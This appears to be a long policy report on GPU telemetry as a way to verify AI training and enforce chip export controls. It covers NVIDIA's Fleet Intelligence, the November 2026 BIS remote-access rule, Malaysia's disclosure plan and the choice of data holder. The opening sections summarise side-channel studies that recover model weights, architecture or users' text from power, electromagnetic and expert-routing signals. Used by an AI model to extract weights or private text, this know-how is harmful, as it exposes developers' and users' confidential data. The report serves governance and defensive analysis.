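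Recovering weights takes far more effort. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, held a probe over the exposed chip of a small NVIDIA computer and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network. They needed on the order of 100,000 recordings and chose the network's inputs. They also placed an antenna up to a metre from a gaming GPU running a language model with about a billion weights. The signal carried traces of the model's inputs and weights, even through glass, but they describe this part as exploratory. An attacker wouldn't always need every weight, because when a company adapts a public model with LoRA, only the small set of added weights is secret.

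Telemetry may also reveal users' text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. In each of its 24 layers, gpt-oss-20b chooses 4 of 32 experts. That allows 35,960 combinations per layer, so each layer's choice can carry about 15 bits, and all 24 layers together can carry up to 363. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes only about 18 bits.

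Expert choices in different layers overlap a lot, but they still carry enough information to recover most of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens and their expert choices, and it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in new 32-token passages from the choices alone. They assumed that an attacker already knew the choices, and they didn't measure any physical signal. They suggest that an attacker could learn the choices by watching which GPUs become active in a data centre that puts different experts on different GPUs. A monitor that polls once a second would average over far too many tokens to do this.

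Traffic between GPUs can also reveal what a user is running. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a spy program that used NVLink's traffic counters and timing to identify which application or AI model was running. With timing alone, its best F1 score (which reflects both missed and mistaken identifications) was 88 to 89 percent on four GPUs and 73 to 82 percent on eight. A monitor using DCGM could collect similar traffic readings.

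| Study | What it recovered | Measurements per second | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Websites, keystroke timing, network structure | Repeated software queries | A program on the same GPU |
| Maia and colleagues | Network structure | 47,000 | A sensor within millimetres of the power cable, and a query of known size |
| *NVBleed* | Which application or model was running | Continuous software monitoring | A program in the same virtual machine |
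| Horvath and colleagues, close up | 288 weights | 20 billion | A probe over the exposed chip |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | Traces of inputs and weights | 4 million | An antenna 25 to 100 cm away |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | 91.2 percent of tokens in short passages | None | A full record of expert choices |

### What about one reading a second?

No published study appears to have tried to recover a model's weights, its detailed structure or its users' text from NVML readings taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari base their case for privacy on what NVML can't access. That is a good argument, but it doesn't measure what information the readings reveal.

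A simple calculation suggests that the text a GPU processes is fairly safe. Nine 4-byte readings per second hold 288 bits. An H100 training a model with 8 billion weights at 40 percent of its peak speed processes about 8,200 tokens per second. At 18 bits per token, that is about 148,000 bits per second, more than 500 times what the readings could hold, and text can't be compressed that much. The margin is much smaller for a GPU that generates a single reply at 50 tokens per second. Even then, recovering the text would require readings that depend almost entirely on the choice of words, and Maia and colleagues found that the current mainly reflects the type of operation.

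Revealing the type of model takes far fewer bits. Picking one of 26 types of neural network takes less than 5, and Tang and colleagues' classifier usually managed it from a minute of similar readings. Heim and colleagues cite another classifier, built on the same MIT data, that distinguished ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. A competitor could use the same method to find out what kind of model a company was training, though these classifiers weren't built for spying. NVML monitoring therefore probably protects the content of the work much better than the general design of the model.

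### Better detection, less privacy

The current probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* shows why accuracy and privacy conflict. Its classifier still worked well at about 38,000 measurements per second, but even that rate is close to the 47,000 that Maia and colleagues used to recover the structure of neural networks from the same kind of cable. Kimpson's monitor sampled more than four times as fast as Maia's.

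Maia and colleagues worked with older GPUs and much smaller networks, and they triggered each recording with a query of known size, so their results don't prove that an inspector's probe would reveal the structure of a large language model. But a developer would have good reason to ask for a test before letting anyone install the probes.

A slower probe might be a compromise. Maia and colleagues write that sampling below 47,000 times a second would make it hard to capture the shortest steps of a network. The optimizer update, the clearest sign of training, can last tens of milliseconds, so a few hundred measurements per second might be enough to detect it. Nobody has tested whether that would work, and the length of the update would still give something away. AdamW moves about 28 bytes per weight, so

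weights updated on one GPU ≤ update time × memory bandwidth / 28 bytes

The signal that exposes training would also help an observer estimate the model's size. For example, an update that takes 0.1 seconds on an H100 involves at most 0.1 × 3.35 × 10^12 / 28, or about 12 billion, weights.

How much detail a monitor needs depends on its task. Pedersen and colleagues estimated FLOP from readings taken every 30 seconds, and readings every second are enough to recognise most ordinary training. Disguised training is harder to recognise. The fast current probe did better on the hardest disguise it was tested against than NVML readings did on theirs, although the two tests differed. The verifier who trusts the operator least probably has the strongest case for detailed data, but that operator is unlikely to want to share it.

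### Safeguards and their costs

Several safeguards can reduce what a verifier learns, but most of them also remove evidence that the verifier might need.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What remains visible | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify on site and send only the verdict | Power curves, memory use, clues to the model's design | When training starts and stops | Can't re-examine the readings later |
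| Sample less often | Length of training steps, brief pauses | Working hours, number of GPUs | May no longer recognise training |
| Send totals instead of traces | Daily patterns, crashes, launch dates | How much computing the customer used | Learns of violations late |
| Delete readings after a few weeks | Past projects, if someone later steals or demands the data | Recent work | Loses evidence about older runs |
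| Log and audit access | Customers, against misuse by staff | Everything, to approved staff | Administration |

Sending only the classifier's verdict, a single yes or no for each window of readings, seems the most promising option for a training detector. A verdict every 30 seconds would still reveal most of the start-up's timetable in the earlier example, but one per week would hide the crashes and most of the timing. The verifier would need proof that nobody had replaced the classifier, and if researchers found a weakness in it, the verifier couldn't apply a better one to old readings.

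Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that cloud companies report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect most customers completely if false alarms were rare, but at Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, they would be very common in a large data centre. If the cloud company automatically reported each one, the regulator would receive a nearly constant stream of information about an innocent customer. Someone at the company would therefore have to investigate before reporting anything.

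Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that limiting how often software can query the GPU, or how precise the readings are, can greatly reduce leakage, and they recommend such limits. But readings every 30 seconds would be too sparse for a training detector to capture most training steps.

Totals work well for checking whether computing use exceeds a threshold. Heim and colleagues also propose anonymous, combined statistics to help governments follow trends in AI development. But if one customer uses most of a data centre, removing its name from the total does very little to protect its privacy.

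Deleting readings quickly can conflict with other aims of monitoring. Seferis and Fist want to detect training runs that a developer has split up over as long as 18 months, and Heim and colleagues want records that could help investigators after an incident. A cloud company could meet both needs fairly well by deleting detailed readings after a few weeks and keeping monthly totals for several years.

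Access controls matter because some cloud companies develop AI models or have invested in companies that do. Their engineers need telemetry to repair GPUs, but their AI teams don't need to see when a rival's training run crashed. Auditing access can discourage such misuse, although it can't stop a government from obtaining the data with a valid legal order.

Other protections help less. With confidential computing, the cloud company can still measure how much power the GPU draws. Adding noise is only partly effective. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the expert choices with random ones, their decoder recovered less text, but not zero. They also recommend shielding the hardware and removing or securing nearby sensors. A developer who followed that advice would be trying to keep out the same kind of sensor that a verifier wants to install.

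### What cloud companies owe their customers

Cloud companies already collect much of this data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of several large and small providers. Providers typically record power use and network traffic, and some also record how busy each GPU is. They share certain customer records with outside companies, for instance to prevent fraud, and with governments that make enforceable requests. By design, they typically can't inspect or keep customers' code, training data or hyperparameters.

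Data-protection law covers only part of what telemetry reveals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, and Heim and colleagues note that it places fewer limits on information about companies. A power curve from a large company's training cluster is therefore unlikely to count as personal data. GPU readings might count if a single researcher rents the GPU, or if the cloud company combines them with logins that show which employee started each job.

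Where the GDPR applies, a cloud company needs a legal basis for each use of the data. A company that collects telemetry to maintain its hardware can't assume it may also use the data to report customers to a regulator. Removing names may not be enough, because the data has to be anonymous enough that nobody can link it back to a person. Sending the data abroad raises further difficulties. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't adequately protect Europeans' privacy.

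The contract is probably the more important protection for information about a company's work. It could limit telemetry to maintenance and specified legal checks, forbid the cloud company's own AI teams from using it, and require deletion by a certain date. It could also require the cloud company to tell the customer about government requests whenever the law allows. A legal duty to report could override some of these promises, so lawmakers would have to decide how much confidentiality customers keep.

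Cloud companies might exchange information about their customers' work to detect divided training runs, but Heim and colleagues warn that this information is commercially sensitive and that sharing it could raise antitrust problems. They recommend technical methods that let companies compare records without revealing them in full.

The simplest way to protect most customers is to exempt them from monitoring. Heim and colleagues propose close checks only for the few companies that use enough computing to develop the most advanced models, with occasional checks for less risky work. A training detector would then pose little risk to a university group with eight GPUs, although its cloud company would probably still collect the same readings to maintain the hardware.

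## Where is GPU telemetry already used to check compliance?

The clearest case so far is Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's software for monitoring GPUs in its customers' data centres. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 to help operators find faults and idle capacity. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) based outside the United States would have to use it, so that US officials could enforce export controls by checking where exported GPUs had ended up. Nobody appears to be using telemetry to enforce a limit on AI training yet.

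### What the software sends to NVIDIA

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent streams telemetry to NVIDIA's own cloud service, where the operator can view it on a dashboard. The agent builds on DCGM and NVIDIA's attestation software. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it does.

NVIDIA says operators should monitor measurements including power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, hardware errors and the condition of the links between GPUs. The software also compares drivers, firmware and settings across servers. NVIDIA's list overlaps heavily with the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's training detector and adds some of the finer measurements that they left out. NVIDIA may therefore already receive most of the data it would need to classify the work running on GPUs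 owned by other companies.

It is less clear whether the readings arrive often enough for a training detector. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software tracks brief power spikes, which suggests fairly frequent sampling. However, NVIDIA presents the data as a way to keep GPUs healthy and busy.

The software uses attestation to check a GPU's identity. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian report on the May release, says that NVIDIA's remote service compares the GPU's firmware with a reference list for that version. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that attestation covers only the last two, which would leave out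 the H100 and H200.

Estimating location is harder. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 on a method that uses the time a server takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond / 2

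If a server answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres, which rules out China but not Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. A slow answer is much weaker evidence because congestion and indirect routes add time, so a server that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be nearby or up to 4,000 kilometres away.

*Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) describes the location as approximate. That may be enough to show that a GPU hasn't gone to China, but not that it is still in the right building. The timing locates only the computer that answers, so a verifier also needs attestation to connect the answer to a particular GPU.

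Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable GPUs or change how they run. According to Exame, NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no remote shutdown mechanism or physical tracker. If a GPU turned up in China, NVIDIA could inform the authorities and refuse to supply the customer again, but the GPU would keep working.

### From management tool to requirement

NVIDIA's software was optional at first. Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. It was still optional when NVIDIA made the service generally available on 11 May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. NVIDIA's documentation page describes the service as a way to monitor GPU health and predict failures, and does not mention export controls.

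The first reported requirement to enrol came in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its GPUs, so most cloud companies would have a strong reason to enrol. NVIDIA had not made clear whether existing partners would have to enrol too.

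US officials suspect that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China, much of it through Southeast Asia. In a case brought in March 2026, prosecutors allege that a company in the region bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to Exame, they say that servers worth about $510 million went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that replicas took their place during inspections. No court has ruled on these claims. A replica might deceive an inspector who counts servers, but it has no GPU to answer an attestation request.

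On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds. It described Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (BIS is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security). NVIDIA also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came just before a series of congressional hearings, including a public one where NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify.

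NVIDIA said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands the company says it runs in its own cloud business. NVIDIA didn't say how many GPUs non-US neoclouds own, so the figure doesn't show what share of them the scheme covers.

TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise companies that don't comply. TecnoAndroid adds that NVIDIA gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would check locations during an audit.

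As worded, the requirement also covers only some of NVIDIA's chips. It doesn't apply to GPUs in a US company's data centre abroad, or to those a foreign company buys for its own use. Older GPUs may also fall outside it. The A100, for example, predates the generations that Fleet Intelligence supports, and Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, that traced shipments of A100s and other GPUs through the region.

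Some members of Congress want the law to require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, starting 180 days after it became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS about credible evidence that a chip had been moved or tampered with. Coverage of the November measures doesn't make clear how far the bill has progressed. NVIDIA presented its requirement as its own decision, so the scheme doesn't depend on the bill, and NVIDIA could presumably relax it without asking Congress.

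### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Tracking exported GPUs does little to stop a Chinese company from renting them abroad. In the mid-2020s, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

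The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Accounts of the rule give several dates because BIS announced it on 15 November and filed it for public inspection the next day. Under the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Morrison Foerster confirm that it was published on 19 November.

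A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, a restricted company more computing power than the rule's threshold. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), whether a licence is needed depends on the end customer, even if the data centre is in an allied country. The rule doesn't ban such services outright, and BIS will consider each application separately.

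The rule can also apply long after a supplier has delivered the chips. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to a restricted company, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, has to get the licence. According to the National Law Review, a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement in advance.

Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. According to Jones Day, if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem or BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

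These checks may have to go beyond the data centre's direct customers, because the rule also covers computing power that a restricted company obtains through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing power. Many existing contracts may not give operators the right to that information.

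Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't comply face restrictions on future exports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer write that it isn't clear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. BIS also now maintains that its chip rules have prohibited such services since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* predicts that this will surprise many companies.

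The legal basis could also be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that export rules didn't apply to computing services, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Morales reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 but that it stalled in the Senate. NVIDIA says it is already applying the new rule worldwide and supports legislation to authorise it.

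### The same servers under three different customers

Suppose a Norwegian neocloud has 1,024 H100s in one building and rents all of them to one customer at a time. Their total processing performance is about 16.2 million, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. None of the customers runs a recommender system, the only type of work the rule exempts. The neocloud has installed Fleet Intelligence, and the GPUs never move.

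| Month | Customer | Work | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | German drug company | Inference | No |
| February | German drug company | Training a model for its own use | No |
| March | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Inference | Yes |
| April | German software company | Training a model for a Chinese company | Yes |

The location and identity checks give the same result in all four months. An inspector who visited in January and April would find the same GPUs in the same racks.

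A training detector would add some information, but it wouldn't show whether the neocloud needs a licence. It should detect the change from inference to training in February, which has no legal effect. In March it would detect inference again, much as in January, although the neocloud now needs a licence. February and April could produce almost identical power curves, yet only April's work requires a licence because, as both Katten and Jones Day point out, the rule extends to customers who train or supply models for restricted companies.

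The neocloud could discover the March problem by checking who owns its customer. The April problem would be harder to discover, because the direct customer is German and the Chinese company appears only in that customer's own contract. If the German company had said it would only run inference, telemetry could reveal a sudden month of training and give the neocloud a reason to ask what had changed.

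Under a limit on training such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, an inspector would instead be most interested in February and April, and the customer's nationality would matter much less.

### Does anyone have to classify the work?

No law or published contract appears to require data centres to classify workloads from telemetry yet. The November measures mostly cover two of the four things a verifier may want to know.

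| Question | Fleet Intelligence requirement | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Identity and approximate location | Licences for shipments to five countries with a high risk of smuggling |
| Who uses them? | Not covered | The main test, including parent companies and intermediaries |
| What kind of work are they doing? | Relevant readings, but no duty to classify the work | Matters mainly for the recommender exemption |
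| How much computing are they doing? | Readings that could support an estimate | Limits the capacity a customer can access, whether or not it is used |

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments there for companies headquartered in the US don't need the new licence, but the exporter must report each month which products it sent, how many, where they went and who will use them. These reports could give BIS a partial register of chips, but they don't cover the work the chips do.

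BIS has little need to separate training from inference, because its stated concern is that restricted companies could use the chips for "training or running" advanced models. A Chinese company that rents enough GPUs to serve a chatbot therefore faces the same licence requirement as one that trains a model on them.

The exemption for recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, does depend on the type of work. The company must file with BIS and use the computing power only for that purpose. Telemetry would be a poor way to check this. Companies also train recommender systems, so detecting training wouldn't show that a customer had broken the conditions. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test whether their method could tell a recommender from a chatbot.

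A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain AI chips to China. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves. The EU's training threshold relies on developers to report their own models.

Commercial terms may change sooner than the law. NVIDIA has reportedly told cloud companies to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services with customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware. Checking this would require measuring each customer's share of the computing. Billing records would probably be enough if the share were measured in rented GPU-hours. If it were measured by the computing actually done, NVIDIA would need readings of GPU activity, which Fleet Intelligence could supply, and the customers' names, which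 would have to come from the cloud company.

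## Who should hold the data, and what do governments object to?

Fleet Intelligence sends readings from data centres in many countries to one American company. A government may object to that even if every data centre in its country obeys the rules. Whoever receives the readings can learn how many GPUs the country has, how busy its companies and universities keep them, and when that changes.

The readings may also reveal military activity. Suppose a defence ministry rents 2,000 GPUs in a building with no other customers. The telemetry doesn't include the ministry's name, but anyone who knows which building it uses could see the GPUs go from half idle to fully busy in the week a crisis begins.

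The recipient also has to obey its own government. NVIDIA could promise to use the readings only for maintenance and compliance checks, but a valid US order could force it to hand them over, and the country the readings came from might never find out. If Huawei asked German data centres to send readings to China, Western governments would probably object for the same reason.

Baker and colleagues consider a list of the hardware a country owns less sensitive than a record of how it uses that hardware. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could help an enemy choose targets. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public records and satellite images to identify sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.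 Telemetry is mostly a record of use, but it leaves out the models and code that Baker and colleagues consider most sensitive.

### Is monitoring a back door?

By December 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned NVIDIA about whether location checks could act as back doors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. TRT World reports that NVIDIA firmly denies this.

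NVIDIA also says that the agent cannot disable GPUs and that customers can audit its code. An audit can show which readings the agent collects and sends, but not what the GPU's secret firmware does or what NVIDIA does with the readings. Tom's Hardware reported in early November 2026 that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, but that may not reassure a neocloud that now has to use the software to prove where its GPUs are.

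These assurances describe the current product, but a government may worry about later versions. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four include kill switches for chips. Both sides would have to accept such an agreement, but the proposals still give a Chinese official some reason to ask whether a later update could add a kill switch.

No European government appears to have commented publicly on the Fleet Intelligence requirement, which reached European neoclouds only on 30 November 2026. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that oversight through US cloud companies could make it harder for those companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. They suggested that the industry develop privacy-preserving standards to build trust. A European ministry choosing a supplier might be similarly wary of any neocloud that reports to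 NVIDIA.

### Could monitoring allow more sales?

The American case for monitoring is partly commercial. In 2025, the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affected harmless uses as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues argued that year that if a verifier could check how buyers used the chips, the government could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules. American companies could then sell more chips, and the government would not have to give up the aims of the bans.

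For this to work, the monitoring has to detect the uses that worry the United States. NVML readings alone can't do that, because they don't show whether a model is for a hospital or an army. The buyer also has to accept the monitoring. When President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy the chip, according to TRT World.

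The November 2026 rule offers little of this bargain to non-American companies. Even if a Malaysian neocloud sent every reading to NVIDIA, its supplier would still need a licence that US-headquartered companies do not. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand in Malaysia to favour US-based customers and operators without links to China (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*, 2026). For a non-US neocloud, the clearest reward for accepting monitoring is still NVIDIA's partner status.

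### Malaysia's plan to collect the data itself

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who operates each data centre and where it is. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were already running.

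The plan would keep the detailed records in Malaysia. If US authorities need confirmation, Johari said, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". The United States would get an answer, but it would have to trust that the Malaysian government had checked properly.

Malaysia has reasons both to cooperate and to be cautious. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. On 18 November, Johari told operators to comply with the US rule but said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips. He said anyone who alleged this would have to produce the shipping documents.

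By 24 November, the plan had narrowed. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Johari said that data centres would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. This may be enough to track smuggled NVIDIA chips, but it would be a poor basis for limiting AI training, because a developer could train a model on Huawei chips that are not in the register.

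The ministry also had no details yet about data centres' customers in China. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, finds this understandable because most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies, which rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers, may not know who ultimately uses the GPUs. Tan wants a secure reporting system that identifies the affected data centres without exposing commercial secrets. The government expects to put its bill before Parliament in 2027, so the law may come too late for the February deadline in the US rule.

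A data center's electricity use doesn't reveal how many GPUs it has, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains. At full power, 10 megawatts could run about 14,000 H100s but only 10,000 B200s, which draw up to 1,000 watts each. It could run far more of either at partial load, and electricity bills also include cooling and other equipment. Inspectors would have to count the GPUs, but Johari didn't say whether the law would provide for inspections or require serial numbers.

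### Five possible holders of the data

NVIDIA's scheme and Malaysia's plan are two of at least five arrangements for who holds the data. Each requires a different party to take something on trust.

| Holder | Who has to trust whom | What leaves the country | If one side withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Operators and their governments trust the chip maker and its government | Detailed readings, if the chip maker is foreign | New readings stop, but the chip maker keeps the old ones |
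| Cloud company | Customers and regulators trust the company | Nothing if the company keeps its records locally, possibly everything if it is foreign | Customers move elsewhere, or the company stops checking |
| National regulator | Other governments trust the regulator | Answers to specific questions | Other governments lose the answers and may restrict chip exports |
| International inspectorate | Member states trust the inspectors and whoever controls them | Inspectors' findings and some records | Inspectors leave, but the GPUs remain |
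| Sealed device on site | Both sides trust a device that each has examined | Only a verdict | Verdicts stop, and the readings stay in the country |

A chip maker can start quickly because it already has the software and a relationship with its customers. An operator can uninstall the agent and keep using its GPUs, although it may struggle to buy more. But it can't take back the readings it has already sent. If relations between the chip maker's country and the operator's country broke down, the chip maker would still have a detailed history of the other country's AI computing.

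**A cloud company** would have a role similar to that of an airline or a bank, according to Heim and colleagues. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and can refuse to let someone board, and banks look for money laundering. For a domestic company with domestic customers, the readings need not leave the country. Oversight is harder when an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, because both governments may claim authority over its records.

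Customers can also escape these checks by moving to a country with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential. A government can also withdraw its rules. Executive Order 14110, which called for checks on foreign cloud customers, was revoked after 15 months.

If a national regulator holds the readings, they stay in the country, but other governments may suspect the regulator of protecting local industry. Malaysia's handling of Speedmatrix shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how far to trust a regulator. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities are investigating over suspected chip diversion and that denies wrongdoing. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), on 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. Six days later, CNA reported that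 Malaysia was investigating it. New evidence or American pressure could explain the change, and the two would justify very different levels of trust in the regulator.

As a partial solution, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require the host government to report violations, since it should usually notice them before an outside verifier does. If it failed to report a large violation, other states could treat that as a sign that it was involved. The United States is already threatening countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could respond with import restrictions or by adding names to the Entity List, its list of parties subject to special export controls.

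**An international inspectorate** is part of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a country would have to report the planned computing and give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

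The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. But the technical body could request copies of the model, and it would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The two rivals would have equal rights against each other. A French or Brazilian developer, however, would have to show both of them far more than telemetry reveals, and its government would have no veto unless it joined the council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

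Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a neutral inspectorate more than a rival's inspectors, because it has less reason to steal secrets. It would take longer to set up, though, and would have no intelligence service of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. One compromise would be a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

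An inspectorate can also operate where ordinary diplomacy is difficult. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

Withdrawal is a serious risk because the draft lets countries keep their GPUs. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might be able to start a prohibited project quickly after abandoning the agreement. If countries had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A country could also leave the agreement as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did before acquiring nuclear weapons.

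**A sealed device** would classify the readings inside the data centre and send out only its verdict. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 GPUs produce about 218 gigabytes of NVML readings a week. A weekly yes or no for the whole site is one bit, so ten years of verdicts would total 520 bits, the size of 65 characters of text.

Baker and colleagues describe a larger version, which they call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the computers that analyse the data. The inspected state guards the room around them, searching people as they leave, blocking wireless signals and checking that only the agreed results get out. The state could still end the arrangement at any time, but not secretly, because the verdicts would stop.

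### Telemetry and the six layers

Whoever holds the data, Baker and colleagues would not want a verifier to depend on one kind of evidence. With further development, each of their six layers could check compliance by itself, and together they would provide backups:

- Security features in AI chips, which could sign records of the code and data that produced a model.
- Network taps, which copy a sample of the data travelling between chips for comparison with the declared work.
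- Sensors outside the chips, which measure power and other signals, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes, with protection and perhaps rewards for employees who report violations.
- Interviews with employees, whose accounts may not match if they are hiding something.
- National intelligence, including human sources and intercepted communications.

NVML readings are not part of any of these layers. They come from the chip, but the on-chip layer needs a signed record of what the chip ran, not just how much power it drew. Baker and colleagues list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods. They think it could be valuable, but its results are too coarse to complete any of the main tasks in their framework.

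The layers that depend on people could make telemetry harder to falsify. In papers on leading models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Most of them would not need to know about a scheme to falsify readings, but a state would still risk being reported by someone who did. That risk may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

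Intelligence is the only layer that can work fully without the inspected state's cooperation, so it would matter most after a withdrawal. Baker and colleagues also suggest that other states could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That would discourage withdrawal, but it would also punish a country that left because it believed the monitors were spying.

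### Why the software can't simply be secret

A cloud company can keep its training detector secret from customers, which makes the detector harder to fool. A rival state is unlikely to accept secret monitoring software in its data centres, because the software might copy models or damage the GPUs. If the inspected state supplied the software instead, the verifying state would worry that it could contain a way to hide training. Both sides therefore have to examine the software before either can trust it.

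Reading a device's source code isn't enough, because the device might run something else. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, open-source devices and perhaps develop them together. Each side would scan the devices to check that nobody had added anything, and take apart a random sample. The devices would also need strict limits on communication, ideally with no internet connection, so that nobody could use them to leak secrets or to sabotage the GPUs remotely.

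The same standard would be much harder to apply to the GPUs' own security features. Malicious firmware could give a false report about itself, so inspectors might have to strip sample chips layer by layer and compare the circuits with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. A software update might not fix a hardware flaw found by the inspection. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is one reason to put the monitoring in separate devices.

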